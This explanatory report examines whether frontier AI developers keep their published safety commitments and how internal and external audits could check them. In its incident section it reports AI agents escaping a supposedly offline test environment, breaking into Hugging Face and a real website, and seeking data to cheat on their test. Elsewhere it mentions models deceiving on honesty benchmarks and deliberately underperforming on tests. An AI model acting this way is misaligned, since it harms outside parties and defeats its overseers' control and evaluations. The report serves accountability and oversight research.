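# Internal and external audit of AI developers' safety commitments

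## What have AI developers promised, and what counts as checking it?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each publishes a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them. The companies wrote these policies themselves and, for the most part, also judge whether they have followed them. Developers, researchers and legislators now disagree about whether someone else should judge this. Much of the disagreement is about what exactly the companies promised and what someone would have to do before claiming to have checked it.

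### Where the promises came from

The first commitments were short and general. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, told the White House they would test their systems before release, let outsiders do some of the testing, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it). They did not say what test results would stop them from releasing a model.

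The same year, METR, a non-profit that designs tests for dangerous AI capabilities, proposed to fill that gap by having developers write down in advance how capable a model may become before stronger protections have to be in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first pilot of the idea to September 2023, when Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, that first version matched levels of capability to required protections, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. The version list on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page begins on 17 May 2024.

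Four days after that, at a government summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind, to define the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. METR later counted twelve published frameworks. They change often. Anthropic alone issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, so anyone checking a promise must first establish which version was in force at the time. Legislators in California, New York and the EU have since drawn on the frameworks, and OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the EU.

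### What a framework contains

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes the usual procedure as two assessments by the company's own staff. Staff first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, they add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Other rules cover who makes the decision and what happens if the safeguards are not ready.

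OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the easiest to follow from start to finish. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, among other things, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release, with certain scores set in advance as warning signs. It tries to test a version that rarely refuses requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model. If the scores leave doubt, OpenAI follows up with slower evaluations, such as trials with human experts.

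The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. For a model that has crossed a threshold, the group also reads a report that lists each way the harm could come about, the safeguard against it, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards are good enough. For a Critical model, OpenAI also commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The month before, OpenAI had said it was rewriting the framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness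 Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, sets similar thresholds but makes a different kind of promise about them. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with roughly an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For these models, Anthropic plans to use at least the protections it already has: classifiers (programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), exemptions only for trusted users, payments to people who report ways around the safeguards, and security controls. The policy also makes a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone.

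Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, in which it assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide what to do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the shareholders. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. Anthropic has dropped the automatic pause in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and now writes that, outside a few scenarios that depend on competitors, it "would strongly consider pausing".

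Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also starts from capability levels at which a model could do severe harm without further protection. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) illustrates the process. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, staff model the threat and assess the model against the capability levels. The report then covers independent outside testing and whether the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Google DeepMind brings in external parties "where required or appropriate". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, welcomes the higher security standard but finds the new governance section thin and the framework as a whole still reliant on internal judgement.

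### Evaluating, verifying, enforcing

People who call for "independent testing" of AI may mean any of three things. Evaluating a model means testing it to measure something, such as the share of hacking exercises it completes. Verifying a claim means examining evidence to decide whether a developer's statement is true, for instance that the model it released is the one it tested. Enforcement means imposing a consequence, such as a delayed release or a fine, when evaluation or verification reveals a problem.

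An auditor can easily do one of these well and the others not at all. An outside laboratory can measure a model accurately and still not know whether the company ever switched on the safeguards it described, because testing a model's abilities doesn't reveal what the company did. A checker who proves a claim false may be able to do nothing except say so. Anthropic's external reviewers can publish their disagreements, and complaints about how Anthropic handled the review, as long as they leave out confidential details. But the company's executives still make the decision, and such a review can put pressure on them only by embarrassing the company.

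The Frontier Model Forum categorizes outside work differently, with only partial overlap. Its "confirmation" category is mostly verification. For example, an outsider might check whether questions about laboratory protocols measure the skill that biologists consider the bottleneck in making a weapon. Under "robustness", outsiders evaluate the model again using methods they choose, and under "supplementation", they provide the developer with expertise or labor. The Forum has no category for consequences and does not cover auditing.

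An audit is broader than any of these. The auditor systematically examines a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, then gives a written opinion. Evaluations and verified claims serve as evidence for that opinion.

Before METR became a separate organisation, its team tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and people began calling it an auditor. In 2024 METR publicly declined the title and asked that nobody regard it as having audited either model. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its results would affect the decision to release. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4, the testers could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and they never had the final version. In early 2023 there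 was also nothing to audit against, since the first safety framework was still months away. Calling the GPT-4 tests an audit would wrongly imply that they involved a standard, a published opinion and some bearing on the release.

### How far the checker stands from the company

Other industries classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the company. In a first-party audit, the company examines itself. In a second-party audit, the auditor has a stake in doing business with the company, such as a customer who inspects a supplier before signing a contract. In a third-party audit, the auditor is neither a supplier nor a customer and should have no stake in the result.

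Internal audit is a first-party check by staff who are separate from the teams they examine and who report to the board. This makes it much more independent than engineers checking their own work. A ministry that buys access to a model and insists on seeing the developer's security controls is carrying out a second-party check. External audit is meant to be a third-party check, carried out by an organisation that the developer neither owns nor manages. The most independent kind of third party is a government inspector who can demand documents.

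Real arrangements are harder to classify, because a checker can be more independent of the developer in some respects than in others. A specialist whom a developer hires for two weeks to attack a model is not an employee. But if the developer chooses the question, pays for the work and keeps the results, the work is close to a first-party check. METR's early pilots were similarly mixed, since METR was a separate team but its access and freedom to speak depended on the companies. Anthropic tries to address some of this in its rules for external reviewers. A reviewing organisation may hold no financial interest in Anthropic, and its revenue, reputation and success should not depend entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic still selects the reviewer, though the Trust must approve the choice.

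### Keeping a promise and promising enough

A company complies with its framework when it does what the framework says, and the framework is adequate if following it keeps the risk acceptable. A developer could set its bioweapons threshold so high that no model would reach it for a decade, and an auditor could still truthfully certify perfect compliance every year. A company can also breach its framework while adding little risk. Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website a 2024 admission that it completed a round of evaluations three days late, a clear failure of compliance that the company judged to pose minimal risk.

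Anthropic's current policy has separate outside checks for procedure and adequacy. About once a year, the company commissions a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. That review is explicitly limited to procedure. External reviewers of the Risk Reports assess adequacy: whether a report has enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, and where they disagree with it. This second review is compulsory only when a report meets two conditions. The report must cover a model that Anthropic has concluded could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or that comes with a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The public version must also omit so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. The Trust can ask for a review at other times. As a result, there may be no outside review of whether Anthropic's models are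 safe enough.

Some promises mix compliance and adequacy in a single sentence. Under OpenAI's framework, a High-capability system "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before release. An auditor can use dated records to check whether the safeguards existed, but not whether they were sufficient, because the framework gives no figure for "sufficiently". A compliance auditor could confirm that the Safety Advisory Group read the report and found the safeguards sufficient. Whether the group was right is a question of adequacy, even though "sufficiently" is part of the promise.

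### One promise, taken apart

Even a narrow, precise commitment takes a lot of work to check. Besides its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic commits to publishing a separate analysis "within 30 days of determining that we have an internally deployed model" whose potential risks, from sabotage by the AI itself or from the automation of research, significantly exceed those of every model it has already analysed in public. A model is internally deployed if the company's own staff or systems use it, whether or not the public ever will. To check whether Anthropic kept this promise in a given case, someone would have to establish five things.

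| Statement to check | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The model was in use inside Anthropic on a given date. | Deployment records and access logs | Anthropic |
| Its potential risks significantly exceeded those of all models already analysed in public. | Test results for the new model; published analyses of the earlier ones | Anthropic holds the results; anyone can read the analyses |
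| Anthropic reached that conclusion on the date it gives, and not earlier. | Dated minutes, drafts and messages; interviews with the staff involved | Anthropic |
| The analysis appeared no more than 30 days later. | The date of publication | Anyone |
| No other internal model fitted the description and went without an analysis. | A complete list of models in internal use, with test results | Anthropic |

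The public can see only the publication date, which proves little without the date of the conclusion, because the thirty days start when the company reaches that conclusion rather than when the model became that risky. If Anthropic's staff took two months to decide, the analysis could appear three months after the first worrying test result and still be on time. To detect such a delay, a checker would need the test results with their original dates, and would probably want to ask the evaluation staff when they first suspected the risk.

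Searching for unreported models is also difficult because even good records of the models Anthropic did report cannot show that there were no others. The checker needs a full list of models, preferably from a source that the safety team did not compile, such as the logs of the computing clusters that run the models.

The word "significantly" also requires judgment, because two competent people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the new model's risks exceed the old ones by enough. A checker could ask only whether Anthropic applied a consistent method, which is a matter of compliance, or could assess the risk directly, which takes much more expertise and access. All five statements could also be true of a model that nobody should have been running, since Anthropic promises an analysis in this sentence, not a safeguard.

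## Have developers kept their safety commitments so far?

For most of the time since 2023, no outsider has had a right to see the logs, minutes and dated test results needed for a proper check. Academics, campaigners and journalists who tried to judge compliance had to work mainly from what the companies chose to publish. They found that the largest developers can document most of what they promised the White House, but that developers have also missed deadlines and released models without reports that their own policies seem to call for. OpenAI and its critics still disagree about what one of the company's most important rules means.

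### Scoring the companies

The most systematic assessment is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored the sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. The eight commitments are often vague, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a program to detect insider threats, and restricts access to staff who need it. Two researchers separately reviewed each company's public documents up to the end of 2024, scoring each indicator 1 if they found enough evidence and 0 if they did not.

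The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Only Anthropic documented an insider-threat program. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had public agreements to share non-public safety information with the government.

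The researchers gave a zero when they found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so an average of 53% doesn't mean that the companies broke almost half their promises. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish such evidence. They have a decent excuse for silence about weight security, since a detailed description of the defenses could help a thief. Some of the companies also do little model development and have few weights to protect.

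The high scores should be read with the same caution. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images, many of them because they make no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation there.

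The two scorers disagreed on 117 of the 480 verdicts, about a quarter, before they discussed their differences. They used the same list of indicators, and the researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team, and an auditor with full access to the company would have the same difficulty.

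The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, assesses more broadly how responsibly AI companies behave. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. A panel of seven outside experts then graded the companies, with no fixed weights for the indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The other three, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed.

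These grades reflect the adequacy of companies' safety commitments at least as much as compliance with them. The panel failed DeepSeek, for example, even though it has not published a full safety framework that it could have violated. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the reviewers' criticism of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their earlier pledges to pause, but a company that changes a pledge has not necessarily broken it.

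A third exercise measured how much outsiders could check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI, the university institute that hosts the index, xAI and Midjourney disclose nothing about the risks of their models or what they do to reduce them.

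Part of the fall comes from changes in method. The researchers rewrote the indicators, added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, and compiled the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, that did not submit a report. But companies that appeared in both years also lost points. OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29, Mistral 37, Anthropic 5 and Google 6. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed in 2024. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs, for example, no longer disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2025.

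Companies usually publish the results of their safety tests, but they often give too little detail about the method for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't rule out that a model was trained on the questions.

All three exercises can score a company too low or too high. A company that protects its models well but says nothing about it scores badly, while one that describes a safeguard it never switched on scores as well as one that uses it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, largely because OpenAI runs many kinds of tests and works with several outside testers. The panel based that grade on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI's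 models escaped from one of the company's test environments and broke into another company's systems. The panel could count OpenAI's tests from the documents but could not inspect the environment in which OpenAI ran them.

### Deadlines, thresholds and missing reports

Individual cases give a better idea of how promises fail, but not of how often they fail. Many of the known cases come from the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and looks for violations. It has little reason to collect promises that companies kept, so a failure rate calculated from its list would be unreliable.

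xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, missed a deadline it had set for itself. Under the commitments made in Seoul, it was due to publish a safety framework by February 2025. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, xAI published a draft that month made up largely of placeholders, and a more complete version only in August.

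The August version had an unusually clear rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on MASK. xAI said the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater when a model carries out tasks by itself. If the written rule had no exception for coding models, xAI broke it, and anyone can confirm this by comparing the two published numbers. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking lied 49% of the time, just under the limit. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI made the model more honest in general or only improved its score on this benchmark.

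Google's compliance is harder to judge because its framework sets no numerical threshold for when an update requires new evaluations. Google commits to run them when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

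When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and was covered by that model's evaluations. Asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had done further safety evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (a short public report on a model's abilities and risks). Gallagher infers from the timing that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, so the public had used a frontier model for seven days with no published report. This is plausible, and Google's deployment records would show whether it is true. Even if Google is right about the underlying model, a score that more than doubled looks like a material increase in performance, and the public has not seen the extra evaluations.

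Anthropic has reported that it completed one round of evaluations three days later than its policy required. This is the best evidence that a company can check itself honestly, because no outsider could have discovered the delay without Anthropic's internal calendar. But little was at stake, and a company that admits small lapses might still hide a large one. The report is therefore only modest evidence about how Anthropic would act if admitting a lapse would seriously harm the company.

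Companies have also kept some promises. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general that the non-profit foundation controlling the company would, within a year, add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks early. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page hostile to the company, concedes that this met the requirement, though it calls the appointment the bare minimum. Google published a safety report along with Gemini 4 Argon. In *AI #190*, the commentator thezvi called the report "robust", although he had yet to write his full review. Both the appointment and the report's publication were publicly visible. The appointment also had a fixed deadline and a state official as a signatory to the agreement, which most safety commitments lack.

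### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In the most instructive case, the two sides agree about most of the facts. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes this as the company's first launch to be treated as High in cybersecurity, a rating that requires safeguards before release. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule this out, so it was "activating the associated safeguards".

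OpenAI introduced safeguards against misuse, such as automated monitoring and a program that reserves advanced abilities for trusted users. The dispute is over protections against the model itself, which are meant to detect whether it deceives its developers, hides what it can do or sabotages safety research. Within days of the release, the Midas Project alleged that the framework required these protections for any model rated High in cybersecurity and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

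OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said a model needs the extra protections only if it combines High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

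The critics rejected both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and found nothing ambiguous in them. The AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. On autonomy, the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

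Outsiders can judge the framework's wording because it is public. It is harder for them to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy, since OpenAI's conclusion depends partly on the judgement of its own staff. OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed the model was dangerous at hacking because it couldn't rule this out, but when it had no reliable test for autonomy, it accepted indirect evidence that the model lacked it and so avoided the extra protections. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as very low scores on the indirect tests. An auditor would want to see those scores and know whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group disagreed.

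Companies have a motive to settle such doubts in their own favor. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, has said that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result, but outsiders cannot verify this.

The dispute also has legal consequences. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and has prohibited misleading statements about compliance. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. When Nolan asked in February, the state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

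In September 2026 the Midas Project made a second allegation under the same law, this time about the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI had published in May. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework committed OpenAI to assessing every new model in four categories (hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assigning it a risk tier from one to three in each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but none of the three system cards mentions a tier.

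OpenAI answered that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of how it manages serious risks, and that the newer document explains how those practices fit specific regulations. It did assess the models under the Preparedness Framework. That assessment covers much of the same ground for hacking, but according to the Midas Project it does not cover loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally, in which case it failed only to publish them. The missing tiers are still a simpler matter than the February dispute, because anyone can check a system card for them and OpenAI did not explain in its statement why they are missing.

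### Who noticed when AI agents reached outside systems

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 provide a different test of self-checking, which is whether developers notice when something goes wrong. In July OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, the models got online through a previously unknown flaw in a server that handled software packages. They then used other flaws and login credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained information that would let them cheat on the test. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reported that OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". METR later investigated how the agents had behaved.

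OpenAI (2026) disclosed two more incidents on 4 August, both from outside evaluators' tests of models' hacking ability. In the first, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated network for models to attack and gave them internet access to download tools. Some of the models used that access for more than downloading tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed, registered accounts with outside services, and made a server carrying attack code reachable from the internet. In the second, the security company Irregular told models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. The invented name of their target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real website.

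The dates for Hugging Face in the table below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from press coverage.

| Incident | Who ran the test | Who noticed first | How long disclosure took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face, the victim | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. |
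| Models leave AISI's simulated network, in a test begun on 25 July | AISI | AISI, the evaluator, on 28 July | AISI told OpenAI on 3 August. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 4 August, seven days after AISI noticed it. |
| Break-in at a real website, date unpublished | Irregular | Apparently Irregular, the evaluator, which told OpenAI on 29 July | OpenAI disclosed the incident on 4 August, six days after Irregular told it. |

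Someone else noticed each of the three before OpenAI did. The Hugging Face case is the strongest evidence against self-checking, because OpenAI was running the test on its own systems and was best placed to see what its models were doing. Yet Hugging Face, which knew nothing about the test, detected the intrusion and stopped it. OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

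The other two cases are weaker evidence. Both evaluators were running the tests themselves, so it is unsurprising that they noticed first. Their own mistakes also contributed to the incidents. Irregular misconfigured its test environment, and AISI never told the agents what they were allowed to do with their internet access. More outside testing therefore also means more places where a test can go wrong. But AISI's monitoring did detect unusual data transfers on the third day after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

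OpenAI took longer to detect the incidents than to disclose them. It informed the public of the Hugging Face attack one day after tracing it to its own agents, and of the other incident one day after hearing from AISI. This is only weak evidence for leaving disclosure to the company, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and AISI published its own account, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping either incident quiet. An incident that only the developer knew about would be a better test.

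After the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use, the same protections at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The attack involved different models in an internal test, so it doesn't prove the critics right about February. But it makes the missing evidence more important, including evidence of which of these protections OpenAI was running in July, whether any of them raised an alarm, and who saw it.

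Three incidents are a very small sample, and the way they became public makes them unrepresentative. If a developer's monitoring stops an agent before it gets out, there is no victim to complain and the developer has little reason to publish anything, so the public rarely hears about successful self-checks. The worst failures may also be missing, because a small company with no security team might never realise that an AI agent had been in its systems. The table also does not show that OpenAI's models misbehave more than others. Of the 19 events AISI identified, 17 involved a model from another developer, which OpenAI did not name, and Irregular reported related incidents with other companies' models in the same test environment.

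## What can an in-house audit do, and what does it need?

Outsiders needn't do all the checking just because OpenAI missed incidents that other people noticed. A company's own staff have advantages that no outsider can match, and listed companies, banks and public bodies routinely use them through an internal audit team. Frontier developers have set up many internal safety bodies, but none of the best-known ones does internal audit. In-house checking is weakest when an employee finds something that management doesn't want to hear, which happened several times at OpenAI in 2026.

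### The case for checking in-house

An outside evaluator has to negotiate for access. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the negotiation over METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's vice president of research and safety wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while an OpenAI researcher on the project worried that METR would see too little. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry. An internal auditor with a standing right to every record would not have to negotiate for access.

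Insiders also know how the company built its systems. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as a reason why outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" internal processes. The Forum represents the developers, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its practical reasons are sound. To repeat a test, an outsider needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which are often hard to get. Some testing techniques would reveal company secrets. A model's answers also vary between runs, so a different result does not prove that the first was wrong. An insider can check what happened in the original run. These advantages help insiders find the truth but don't make them more likely to report it.

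Speed matters because developers release major models roughly every 110 days, according to a figure from the research group Epoch AI cited in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, a yearly review would happen once every three releases or so. Gomez and colleagues also find that outside checks largely miss the stage when a developer uses a new model only internally. An internal team can start work while the model is still in training.

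An in-house audit avoids the risk that outside auditors will leak secrets, but employees could still leak them. In October 2026 the US Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects.

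Staff may also speak more freely to a colleague who is bound by the same confidentiality rules than to an outsider who will publish a report. An engineer who half suspects that a test was badly designed can mention it to an internal auditor without exposing a trade secret or embarrassing her team in public. But this works only if she trusts the auditor not to give her name to her manager.

The last argument for in-house audit is that it leaves responsibility undivided. If an outside auditor approves a release and the model then does serious damage, the developer can point to the approval, and the auditor can point to whatever the developer failed to show. A company that audits itself can't shift the blame this way. According to CNBC (2026), the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 similarly makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology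 safely". However, undivided responsibility is only useful if someone can penalize the company for its failures.

Together, these arguments make a strong case that developers need good checkers of their own, but a much weaker case against having outside checkers too. The Forum does not use them to argue against outside checkers.

### Three lines

Many companies organise their internal checks using the Three Lines Model, which is especially common in finance. Each line is a group of people with a different relationship to a risk, such as the risk that a new AI model could help someone make a biological weapon.

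The first line is the team that builds and releases the model. It is responsible for the risk, so it has to make sure that the tests happen and the safeguards work. The second line is made up of specialists in risk, security or compliance, who advise the first line but also monitor and challenge it. They might write the rules for scoring the biology tests, or ask why the team left out a test.

Internal audit is the third line. Its staff examine whether the other two lines did their jobs and used sound methods, and they report to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee. They do not build models or write the rules for testing them. Outside auditors and regulators are not part of the three lines.

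The second line cannot do the work of the third line, internal audit, because it would be judging its own rules and advice. The board needs internal audit because most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, contrasts the chief risk officer, who tells the board how large a risk is, with the chief audit executive, who leads internal audit and tells the board how far it can trust that report.

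In practice, auditors begin by working out what could go wrong and which processes are supposed to prevent it. The chief audit executive then proposes a plan of audits for the coming months, and the board approves it. Gomez and colleagues divide the possible audits at a frontier developer into three levels:

| Level | What the auditors examine | How long the findings stay useful |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether the tests measure real dangers, and whether safeguards such as classifiers hold up under attack | Briefly, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards |
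| System | Whether access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response work in daily operation | Longer, because these controls change more slowly than models |
| Governance | Who can stop a release, who can overrule them, and whether worries reach the right people | Longest, because companies seldom change these arrangements |

Model audits are also the most expensive and the most likely to delay a release, while governance audits cost little and need few AI specialists. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements from companies that have run such audits. Still, they suggest that a developer has little excuse for putting off the governance audit. A system audit could have been valuable at OpenAI before July 2026, because auditors would have checked whether the test environment was really cut off from the internet and whether anyone was watching the logs.

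### Schuett's proposal and its limits

Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, argues that frontier developers should set up a third line, by which he means a permanent team and not just any check done inside the company.

Such a team could identify where the company's evaluations are misleading. Staff may never have tested for a particular ability, or laboratory results may be a poor guide to how people will use the model. Those who interpret the results are often those who built the model and want to release it. A model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do. Internal auditors could question the choice of tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations.

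In-house auditors could also check whether the company follows its safety framework. Because a pause is so costly, staff face the kind of pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. Schuett suggests that auditors attend the relevant meetings, interview staff and read the documents to see whether people take the commitments seriously or are merely ticking boxes.

An internal audit team would give the board a source of information that executives do not control. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information. Altman returned within days, and most of those directors left. Schuett doubts that anyone can say what an internal audit team would have changed, but the episode shows how much can depend on whether directors trust what executives tell them.

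Internal audit could also receive reports from whistleblowers. If an engineer thinks a model is dangerous and her manager threatens to fire her for saying so, she could go to the auditors without sending sensitive information outside the company. The auditors could take the matter to the board and advise her how to protect herself. Schuett acknowledges that this isn't a typical job for internal audit.

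Schuett concedes three main limitations. First, internal audit causes friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that added weeks or months. Second, senior managers can capture an audit team through informal influence, even if the organisation chart says it is independent. Third, the quality of an audit team depends on its members, and few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. There is also not yet an established method for auditing AI safety.

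Schuett thinks the benefits outweigh these problems, and he cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These studies give his proposal limited support, because well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors, and because financial auditors work with accounting standards that have no equivalent in AI safety. Schuett does not want to rely on companies volunteering. He recommends using outside auditors as well and expects that regulation will eventually be necessary, since developers should not "grade their own homework".

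### What the developers have now

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have people who oversee safety, but most of those people take part in decisions that an auditor would need to examine.

| Body | What it does | Is it an audit function? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves Risk Reports and decides what to do next, together with the chief executive | No. An auditor would have to examine these decisions. |
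| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receives Risk Reports, approves some decisions and approves the choice of external reviewers | No, but an audit team could report to it. |
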